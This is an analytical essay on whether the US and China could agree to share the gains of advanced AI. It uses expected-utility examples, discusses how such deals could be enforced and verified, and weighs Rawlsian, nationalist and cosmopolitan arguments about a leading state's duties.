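Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a numerical example. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other will fall back to 1. Both think the odds are even. Each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so its utility is the logarithm (to base 10) of its resources. Without a deal, each side's expected utility is

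½ × log 10,000 + ½ × log 1 = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2.

The logarithm of 100 is also 2, so the gamble is worth the same to each side as a sure 100 units. An agreement to split the 10,000 units evenly would give each side 5,000, which is fifty times as much.

Both sides can prefer the even split when one is more likely to win than the other. If a side's chance of winning is *p*, the gamble has an expected utility of 4*p*, while half the resources have a utility of log 5,000, or about 3.70. The side therefore prefers the even split if *p* is below about 0.925. The same is true of its rival, so both prefer the even split as long as each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

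This result depends on the logarithm. If utility were simply proportional to resources, the gamble at even odds would be worth

½ × 10,000 + ½ × 1 = 5,000.5,

which is slightly more than the 5,000 from an even split. At other odds, the likelier winner would want more than half. The least that the two sides would accept always adds up to 10,001 units, one more than they have to divide, so no deal could benefit both.

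The table adds two other attitudes to risk. The last row uses the degree of risk aversion that US federal guidelines assume for cost-benefit analysis, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse.

| Utility of resources *r* | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble at even odds | Both sides prefer an even split if each side's chance of winning is between |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 5,000.5 | Never |
| √*r* | 2,550 | 30% and 70% |
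| log *r* | 100 | 8% and 92% |
| −1/*r*^0.4 | 5.3 | 1% and 99% |

The guidelines are about ordinary people's money, and governments may value power differently. A government that saw any strong rival as a permanent threat might value half the world's resources much less than half as much as all of them. But the logarithm seems reasonable for the worst outcome, because almost any state would consider losing its independence a disaster.

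Much of the gain from a deal comes from avoiding this worst outcome. Suppose both sides expected the winner to be generous and leave the loser with 1,000 units instead of 1. With logarithmic utility, the gamble would be worth about 3,160 units. Both sides would prefer an even split only if each side's chance of winning was between about 30% and 70%. A state that convinced its rival of its good intentions would therefore weaken the rival's motive for a deal.

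Safety can give both sides a reason to agree even when utility is proportional to resources. Suppose, as in case 3, that the risk of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing is 20% in a race and 5% under an agreement. If each side is equally likely to win, the race is worth 0.8 × 5,000.5, or about 4,000 units, to each, while the agreement is worth 0.95 × 5,000 = 4,750. Both sides would accept an even split as long as each side's chance of winning was between about 41% and 59%. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that if cooperation makes great abundance more likely, a state can get more from a smaller fraction of it than from trying to win everything.

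### Waiting and overconfidence

The possible gain from a deal shrinks as one side pulls ahead. Forethought calculates this gain as the total of 10,000 units minus the least each side would accept.

| Chance that the United States wins | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
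| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

If both sides reason well from the same evidence, neither the weaker side nor the stronger can expect its odds to improve by waiting, because it would already have changed its estimate. Waiting can also shrink the expected gain from a deal. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning, and in a year this will be either 80% or 100%, with equal probability. About 8,400 units would be left over at 80%, and there would be nothing to gain from a deal at 100%. The average is about 4,200, compared with 6,016 today. The stronger side might still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share now, and both can end up better off than if they had waited.

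This assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger. In a crisis, both might expect to win. They quote President Trump insisting that the United States is leading China and will stay ahead. With logarithmic utility, both sides could be very overconfident and still reach a deal. If each thought it had a 90% chance of winning, each would want at least 3,981 of the 10,000 units, so they could still agree on an even split. If each thought it had a 95% chance, each would want at least 6,310, and no division could satisfy both. With square-root utility, an even split would fail once both sides put their chances above 70%.

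Some governments may not think they are taking this gamble. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. Chinese leaders who expect no state to gain a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to guard against one, though they might accept a deal that required little of them. Talks are at least possible, and according to the think tank CNAS (2026), the prospects for AI diplomacy have improved since the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026.

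### Enforcing the deal

Once a state is confident that it could take nearly everything, it has a strong reason to break the deal. Other countries usually respond to broken treaties with sanctions or by refusing to trust the offender again, but neither would matter much to a state that could dominate them.

The leading state might try to prove in advance that it could be trusted, for instance by giving up something valuable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why such sacrifices may fail to convince. A sacrifice is convincing only if a state that planned to break its word would refuse to make it. But an aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one by keeping rivals from attacking before it becomes dominant, so it would be willing to sacrifice at least as much. Even a sincere government can be replaced, or can change its mind once it has the power to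 dominate.

Forethought discusses several ways to make a deal hold. One is for the two sides to grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations. Suppose that keeping the deal is worth 5 a year to each side. A side that breaks it gets 9 for one year and then 2 a year under retaliation. If each side values next year's results at *d* times this year's, keeping the deal is better when

5/(1 − *d*) > 9 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*),

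so *d* must be above 4/7, or about 0.57. Patient states would keep the deal. But if breaking it gave one side a decisive strategic advantage, the other could not retaliate, and the cheat would get 9 every year. However patient the two sides were, cheating would then pay.

Balanced growth therefore works only if no single violation can be decisive and each side can see what the other is doing. Under Cold War arms treaties, the two sides monitored each other with satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that each side remained vulnerable to retaliation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a similar arrangement for AI, in which states would build verification devices into many of their data centre chips. That 2025 proposal also relies on retaliation, since a state that caught another cheating would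 probably stop complying itself. The main weakness of balanced growth is that a state might develop the decisive technology in secret, perhaps using undeclared chips.

The two sides could also agree on terms for a limited period, such as 20 years, and promise to renegotiate before it ends. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. A short agreement is easier to sign, but whichever side is stronger when it ends can demand better terms. Both sides know this, so they might race to be stronger by the deadline and wreck the original deal.

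AI might make binding promises possible. Each side could hand some military decisions to an AI system that would retaliate against violations even if that side's government no longer wanted to. A state could also install a system that would damage the state's own assets if it broke the deal, such as Patell and Guest's example of a switch that would cut the power to a country's main military data centres if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar mechanism, in which a complaint of serious violations would automatically restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

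Such a device is only useful if the other side can check that it works, which is difficult without access to military secrets. An enemy might also fake an attack to trigger it, and a state could build new AI systems without it. A more conventional version is for the state to keep many of its chips in a foreign country. The state could use them remotely, but the host could destroy them if the state broke its word. However, the threatened loss would have to outweigh the gains from domination, which might be enormous.

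The most ambitious idea is for the United States and China to build a common enforcer, such as a military force run by AI systems and strong enough to deter them both. Someone might seize control of it, although Forethought suggests that AI systems designed by both sides could be hard to tamper with and easy to verify. That may eventually be true, but Patell and Guest describe making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests as an unsolved technical problem. Until someone solves it, neither side could be sure that the enforcer would still uphold the treaty if someone hacked it. The two countries could also merge some of their functions and become too dependent on each other to fight, as members of the European Union have done. But that took Europe decades, and a lead in AI might become decisive much sooner.

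Readers of Forethought's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), proposed other kinds of cooperation. One suggested that the United States and China build a single superintelligence together, partly because two separate ones might threaten each other or go to war. Michael Dickens replied that if the two governments could cooperate that closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do so safely.

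Forethought is unsure whether a deal would hold but is "more hopeful than not". The most promising deals seem to be those that prevent either side from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A promise by the eventual winner to hand over half its resources is much weaker, because the loser has no way to enforce it. An imperfect promise could still help prevent war. Patell and Guest note that rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the leader would use it to destroy them, so a little reassurance might be enough to stop them from attacking. Persuading a state to give up its own chance of winning takes much stronger guarantees.

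### Agreeing before anyone understands the terms

The deals have to come early, when people understand least about what they are giving up. Forethought compares this with why children aren't allowed to take on debt or get tattoos. Some regret is unavoidable, because the likely winner of a fair bet will always wish afterwards that they hadn't shared the prize. The worry is that a party will later realise it reasoned badly, even given what it could have known at the time.

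Russia's privatisation in the 1990s is a warning. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A government that didn't understand what AI would make valuable could sell its country's future in the same way, and its citizens might never be able to earn it back.

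Forethought considers several safeguards, mostly with private deals in mind:

- The parties would have to show that they understood what they were agreeing to.
- An impartial body could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it. Courts already cancel some contracts made under duress or by mistake, but the grounds could be broader. The parties could also let a future AI model decide.
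- Nobody could commit more than a fraction of their future resources, such as 10%.
- Rules could prevent people from using what they gained to build weapons or seriously harm others.

All of these have flaws. A superpower seems unlikely to take a test to show that it understood a treaty, and a broad right to cancel would let the likely winner back out easily. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the summary, suggested agreeing only on general principles and leaving the details to wiser people in the future. This would avoid some early mistakes, but the winner would have to accept those people's interpretation of the principles.

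A limit on how much each side commits looks more useful, and it costs surprisingly little. Suppose that the winner keeps 9,000 units and gives the loser 1,000. At even odds, each side's expected utility is

½ × log 9,000 + ½ × log 1,000 = log 3,000,

so promising a tenth raises the value of the gamble from 100 units to 3,000. Even a promise of 1% would raise it to about 995. Most decisions about the future could then wait. The drawback is that a loser with a tenth of the resources might be too weak to make the winner keep its promise, whereas two sides with 5,000 units each could deter one another.

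### How real uncertainty differs from the moral veil

Forethought compares early deals with the veils of Harsanyi and Rawls. The more equally uncertain the parties are about who will lead, the more their agreement should resemble one that makes people better off overall. Once they know who is ahead, the terms depend more on what each side could do without a deal. Forethought accepts that the comparison is imperfect because real states are behind only a partial veil.

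But how well each side could do without a deal already affects the terms behind this partial veil. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, China would accept as little as 2.5 units out of 10,000. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the terms that maximise the product of their gains in utility. Here that would give the United States about 8,850 units and China about 1,150. The split follows each side's power, like Braithwaite's division of the evenings between Matthew and Luke. Even odds don't guarantee fair terms either. Both sides would gain from any split that gave each more than 1%, so a tougher negotiator could get most of the rest.

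The moral veil would hide both these odds and which person each party was, but real leaders know who they are. Two dictators who were uncertain which of them would win could agree to divide the world, and the deal would protect both regimes without giving their subjects any rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about power within a country might help, but only where citizens can still impose limits on their own government.

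The moral argument also still applies when one side is certain to win, but the selfish motive for sharing disappears. A weaker state might then have to rely on threats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a 2025 scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war if American development continues. The two countries agree that the United States will slow down and let China verify this, perhaps with some sharing of economic benefits. China gets these terms because a war with it could be nuclear, and most countries can't make such a threat.

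Still, unlike the moral veil, real uncertainty can persuade a government that doesn't care about justice. Forethought also gives an impartial reason to welcome a deal between the great powers. Two systems would allow comparison and more than one set of values, while a single ruler could impose their own values on everyone. Both Harsanyi's parties and Rawls's might prefer such a deal to a race, but it wouldn't satisfy them, because they might turn out to live outside those powers.

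### Countries with no chance of winning

About 79% of the world's people live in neither the United States nor China. If their countries have no chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the gamble is worth log 1 = 0 to them, so anything above 1 unit would make them better off. The great powers therefore have little need to offer them more than that, and could make the deal without them.

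Forethought says that voluntary deals improve the parties' prospects and hurt nobody else. The second point is doubtful when a deal divides future resources that other countries might also claim. Two powers that trusted each other would also have less need to compete for smaller countries' support.

A rough calculation shows how much the excluded people matter behind a global veil. It assumes that everyone's utility is the logarithm of what their group controls, and that the groups are Americans (4% of the world's people), Chinese (17%) and everyone else. A race that either country is equally likely to win gives people in those two countries an expected utility of 2 and everyone else 0. An even split between the two countries raises their people's utility to 3.70 but leaves everyone else at 0. If the two powers instead each give a tenth of their half to everyone else, they keep 4,500 units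 each and the rest get 1,000.

| | People in the two leading countries (21%) | Everyone else (79%) | World average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Even split between the two powers | 3.70 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Even split, with a tenth for everyone else | 3.65 | 3 | 3.14 |

The third arrangement ranks far above the others on average utility and on any rule based on how the worst-off group fares. The two powers lose very little by agreeing to it, but their uncertainty about which of them will win gives them no selfish reason to do so.

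Some countries could get better terms because the leaders need them. Babic and Wong (2026), in an essay for *Fortune*, argue that medium-sized powers can gain bargaining strength from alliances and from specialities such as Saudi Arabia's energy or India's engineers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly expects that states with particular leverage over AI development might join the United States and China on its executive council. This would make control less concentrated, but a country with no energy, engineers or chip factories to offer would remain outside, even though its people have the same claim behind the veil as anyone else.

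The need for verification could give more countries some influence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report on verification in general, argues that rival states might cooperate only if they can check each other's compliance. The United States and China would also need to know that neither was hiding data centres abroad and that no third country was catching up, so they would want other governments to allow inspections and control chip sales. In return, those governments could ask for a guaranteed share of the benefits and a vote on the rules. They would have to bargain together, since the great powers could easily do without most of them individually. They would also have to bargain early, because two powers with highly capable AI and a common enforcer might no longer need their permission.

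Even this may not be enough for the poorest countries. Their best hope is that the great powers would lose little by sharing. Forethought notes that the great powers could spend some of the gains from their deal on moral causes, and in the example above, giving up a tenth lowers their own utility only from 3.70 to 3.65. A government with fairly weak moral motives might accept that loss. Persuading it to give the poorest countries a say over its AI would be much harder, because that would limit what it could do with everything it kept.

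## What would the agreement ask of a state that already leads?

In late 2026, American companies own the strongest AI models. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese and some months behind. No state has a decisive strategic advantage yet, but an agreement to share control would require the United States to give up more than any other country.

### What governments have said and signed

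The American government openly rejects shared control. The White House's AI plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), opens with President Trump's statement that the country must achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg proposed partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme", as Roytburg reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

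A week later, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), whose title uses the administration's term for AI, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord may make American systems safer, but it gives no other country a say over them.

China is friendlier to international institutions. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports in *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) that on 24 November China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology and opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty. In July, 29 countries including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan had signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation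 Organization in Shanghai. At its launch, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

The new organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, but they don't give Laos a vote on what Chinese companies build. Roytburg also reports that when leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures in September, neither China nor the United States supported them. A country that is behind has an interest in rules that restrain the leader, so China's statements are weak evidence of how it would behave if it were ahead.

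China and the United States have agreed on something narrower. After a summit in September, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would also involve sharing methods for testing models. These measures could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but each country remains free to build whatever AI it likes.

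Interest in AI elsewhere has grown quickly. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. But governments disagree about whether to govern it jointly. Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports that at a Security Council meeting in September, France wanted common rules and a global mechanism within the UN, while Russia said that each state should decide on its own controls. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the same meeting against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance".

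### When others may not comply

Rawls's parties choose principles on the assumption that everyone will comply with them, an approach he calls ideal theory. Non-ideal theory comes afterwards and covers what to do when some people break the rules, or when conditions are too poor for people to follow them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the non-ideal cases in his international theory are aggressive states and societies burdened by poverty and failing institutions.

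A leading state can accept shared control as an ideal but refuse to act on it alone, because a worse rival might overtake it. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump gave a version of this reason in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The argument need not be selfish, since people in other countries might also prefer the present leader to its rival. Take the values from case 1, where shared control gives everyone 70 and outsiders get 80 under a good unipolar government and 10 under a bad one. Suppose that the leader has a 70% chance of governing well and its rival only a 30% chance. If the leader keeps control, people in neither country can expect 10 + 70 × 0.7 = 59. If it holds back, there is some chance *q* that the rival takes control, and otherwise control is shared. They can then expect

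*q* × (10 + 70 × 0.3) + (1 − *q*) × 70 = 70 − 39*q*,

which is better than 59 only if *q* is below about 0.28. If the rival was more likely than that to take over, most of the world's people would be better off if the leader kept its lead.

Maximin also no longer gives a clear answer, because the guaranteed 70 under shared control assumes that everyone complies. If a rival might cheat and take control, the worst outcome is 10 whether or not the leader holds back.

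However, somebody has to estimate these percentages, and most governments believe that their rivals would be worse. If the parties chose a rule that let a state keep control whenever it judged its rival more dangerous, Washington and Beijing would both claim the exception, and the rule would work almost exactly like "whoever gets there first keeps control". The parties would want a test that other countries could check, such as whether the rival had refused inspections.

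Rawls uses a similar test for intolerant groups within a country. He thinks a tolerant society may restrict such a group's freedom only when the society believes, sincerely and with good reason, that its own security and free institutions are in danger. In *The Law of Peoples* he also accepts that liberal states need to keep some nuclear weapons while aggressive states exist. By analogy, a leading state could keep enough of its lead to deter a dangerous rival, but this would not entitle it to rule anyone.

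### Restraint if others reciprocate

The most natural answer to the leader's fear is to make its restraint conditional on its rival's. Rawls describes an assurance problem, in which people are willing to do their part in a fair scheme only if they are confident that enough others will do theirs. He also thinks that everyone has a duty to help create just institutions that don't yet exist, provided the burden on them isn't too great. Applied to AI, this duty means a leader can't simply wait for its rival to go first. It would have to propose terms, allow inspections and keep to the agreement as long as its rival did.

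The parties would have good reason to choose this rule. If the assurance works, the rule restores the guaranteed 70 that made shared control attractive in case 1, without requiring any state to make itself vulnerable to a rival. It should apply only to states that could catch up, because otherwise any small country could end the agreement by refusing to sign.

But a purely reciprocal rule would leave out countries with no advanced AI programme to restrain, where most people live. It is reasonable for a state to give up a military advantage only if its rival reciprocates, but a farmer in Laos's protection from whichever state wins the AI race shouldn't depend on whether Laos has anything to offer in return.

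The leader can also take some steps before anyone reciprocates. If it is six months ahead, it can spend three months on safety tests without losing first place. But it must know the size of its lead, and a rival may have stronger systems that it hasn't released.

### Holding the lead in trust

Alternatively, the leader could keep its systems but hold them in trust for everyone. In law, a trustee controls property for the benefit of other people, must account for its use, and can be removed for abusing it. A trust for AI would set binding limits on what the leader could do and a date for it to hand over control.

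Forethought's plan for a coalition of democracies has several features of a trust, though it isn't described as one. Its treaty is temporary, and the model specification must not make the AI loyal to any single country or person. Half the computing power would be outside the United States. Each of the nine founding members would hold part of the encrypted models, and the leaders of all nine would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Forethought admits that the United States might refuse this, and suggests a weaker version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

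The plan also includes promises to countries that don't join. The project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty or to persecute people, and it would reserve 10% of its shares for countries "in good standing", half divided equally between countries and half by population. But the members would decide which countries were in good standing, so they could remove countries that displeased them. The handover has a similar weakness, because the United States would have enough votes to block any change to the treaty, including a permanent arrangement it disliked.

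A date for handing over is valuable to parties who don't know their generation. Suppose that a person has 60 years left to live and that a bad unipolar government rules for the first 10 before control is shared. Their average over those years is

(10 × 10 + 50 × 70)/60 = 60,

instead of 10 if the bad government never ends. People could also accept a temporary loss of power more easily than a permanent one, so a trust would reduce the strains of commitment.

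A government that ruled badly would also be the least likely to leave on time. After the First World War, for example, the League of Nations gave South Africa the territory that is now Namibia to administer as a "sacred trust". The UN General Assembly ended this mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed, and Namibia became independent only in 1990. South Africa faced sanctions and a guerrilla war, whereas a state with a decisive strategic advantage might face no such pressure.

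The parties would therefore accept a trust, like a guaranteed minimum, only if other countries could enforce it from the start. The shared shutdown switches matter more than the date in the treaty, but even they would fail if the leader secretly built a second set of data centres.

### Duties that don't depend on others

Some duties don't depend on reciprocity. Rawls thinks people have natural duties, such as not harming the innocent and helping those in need, whether or not they have agreed to anything. A leading state could refrain from threatening peaceful countries, and share medicines and other benefits of AI, even if its rival did neither.

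The parties would want these duties to be unconditional because the duties protect people who have no bargaining power, and meeting them usually does little to weaken the leader's security. Sharing a vaccine designed by AI, for example, doesn't help a rival build weapons. Governments have also accepted much of this in principle. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits.

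The exact limits are harder to settle because advanced chips can run a hospital's diagnostic system or a military one, and a model that designs drugs might also help someone design a toxin. In the November speech, Fu also objected to stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers, while the United States would say that some are necessary. A reasonable compromise is for the leader to share finished products, give supervised access to its models, and withhold only what would give a rival a serious military advantage.

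These duties would improve outsiders' lives without giving them any control, so they can't replace the other two answers. They apply immediately, while the leader is still trying to negotiate the rest.

### Duties to compatriots

All three answers ask a government to give weight to foreigners' interests. Many people think a government's first duty is to its own citizens, who elected it and paid for the research. If so, a government that gave away a lead in AI would fail its citizens, much as a lawyer who gave away a client's case would fail the client.

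The philosopher David Miller defends special duties to compatriots in *On Nationality* (1995) and *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). He compares nations with other valuable relationships, such as friendship. A friendship couldn't survive if each friend treated the other exactly like a stranger, so special concern is part of being friends. Miller thinks nationality is valuable in this way too, since it gives people a shared identity and a sense of continuing a common project. He also argues that people who identify with one another are more willing to pay taxes for one another's schools and pensions, and to trust a government they voted against.

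Miller thinks a loyalty creates duties only if the relationship is valuable in itself, special concern is an essential part of it, and it is not founded on injustice. The last condition excludes loyalty to a gang of thieves.

Robert Goodin reaches a similar conclusion from an impartial starting point in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). A crowded beach is safer if each lifeguard watches one stretch of water than if they all try to watch everyone. In the same way, the world may do better if each state looks after its own citizens. But Goodin's argument is weaker when some people have no effective state to protect them, because then others must help. It also doesn't permit a state to harm another state's citizens.

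Alasdair MacIntyre takes a more radical position in *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (1984). He thinks people learn morality from a particular community, and that patriotism and impartial morality are "systematically incompatible" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). When two communities need the same scarce resource, a patriot supports their own community, even if an impartial judge would not. A decisive strategic advantage is an extreme case of such a resource, because only one state can have it.

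Cosmopolitans can accept much of this. In *Justice Without Borders* (2004), Kok-Chor Tan argues that people may favour their compatriots within a just global order, but that their partiality can't determine what that order should be. A mother may help her son prepare for an exam, but if she is also the examiner, she may not give him extra marks. Likewise, a government may spend its fair share of AI's benefits on its own citizens, but its partiality towards them doesn't entitle it to decide how large that share is or who controls the technology.

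The veil supports this reply without requiring people to give up their attachments. The parties know that people care about their compatriots, and would want rules that allow this. They also know that they may be the foreigners whom another government is willing to sacrifice.

Miller's view doesn't support unipolar control either. He rejects global equality, partly because nations value different goods and there is no agreed way to compare what they have. But he thinks states must respect human rights everywhere, avoid exploiting vulnerable people, and leave other nations able to govern themselves. A state that used AI to overrule foreign parliaments would violate the self-determination he wants to protect. MacIntyre's position offers more support, but it gives a rival's citizens an equally good reason to resist, so it can't be the basis of an agreement between the two states.

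### When security is at stake

A country that follows fair rules while its rival breaks them could lose its independence, which is a far greater loss than the few marks the examiner's son loses if his mother is fair. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that moral laws always bind people to want peace, but that people don't have to act on those laws if doing so would make them easy prey. Tan's reply assumes a just global order, which does not exist for AI.

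This objection is serious because it rests on a right of self-defence rather than on partiality. Rawls includes that right among his principles for peoples, and parties who didn't know their nationality would want every country to have it. A leading state can therefore appeal to its security in terms that everyone could accept, but it has to accept the same limits as everyone else. It may do what is necessary to avoid domination by a rival, but it can't count its citizens' wealth or prestige as part of their defence.

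The hard case is a state that can stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage only by gaining one first. If a state were really in this position, the right of self-defence would allow it to stay ahead, and the cosmopolitan reply could not require it to stop. But the state would still have to look for alternatives, such as an agreement that kept both states from gaining the advantage. "Unchallenged" dominance is a much larger aim than defence, and if every state pursued it in the name of security, all of them would be less secure.

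The security argument also weakens as the leader becomes stronger. A state that is a few months ahead can't yet dominate the world and has good reason to fear its rival. Once it has a decisive strategic advantage, no rival could conquer it, so it could no longer use that fear as a reason to refuse inspection and binding limits. It may still need to stop others from building dangerous systems, but it could do that under those constraints.
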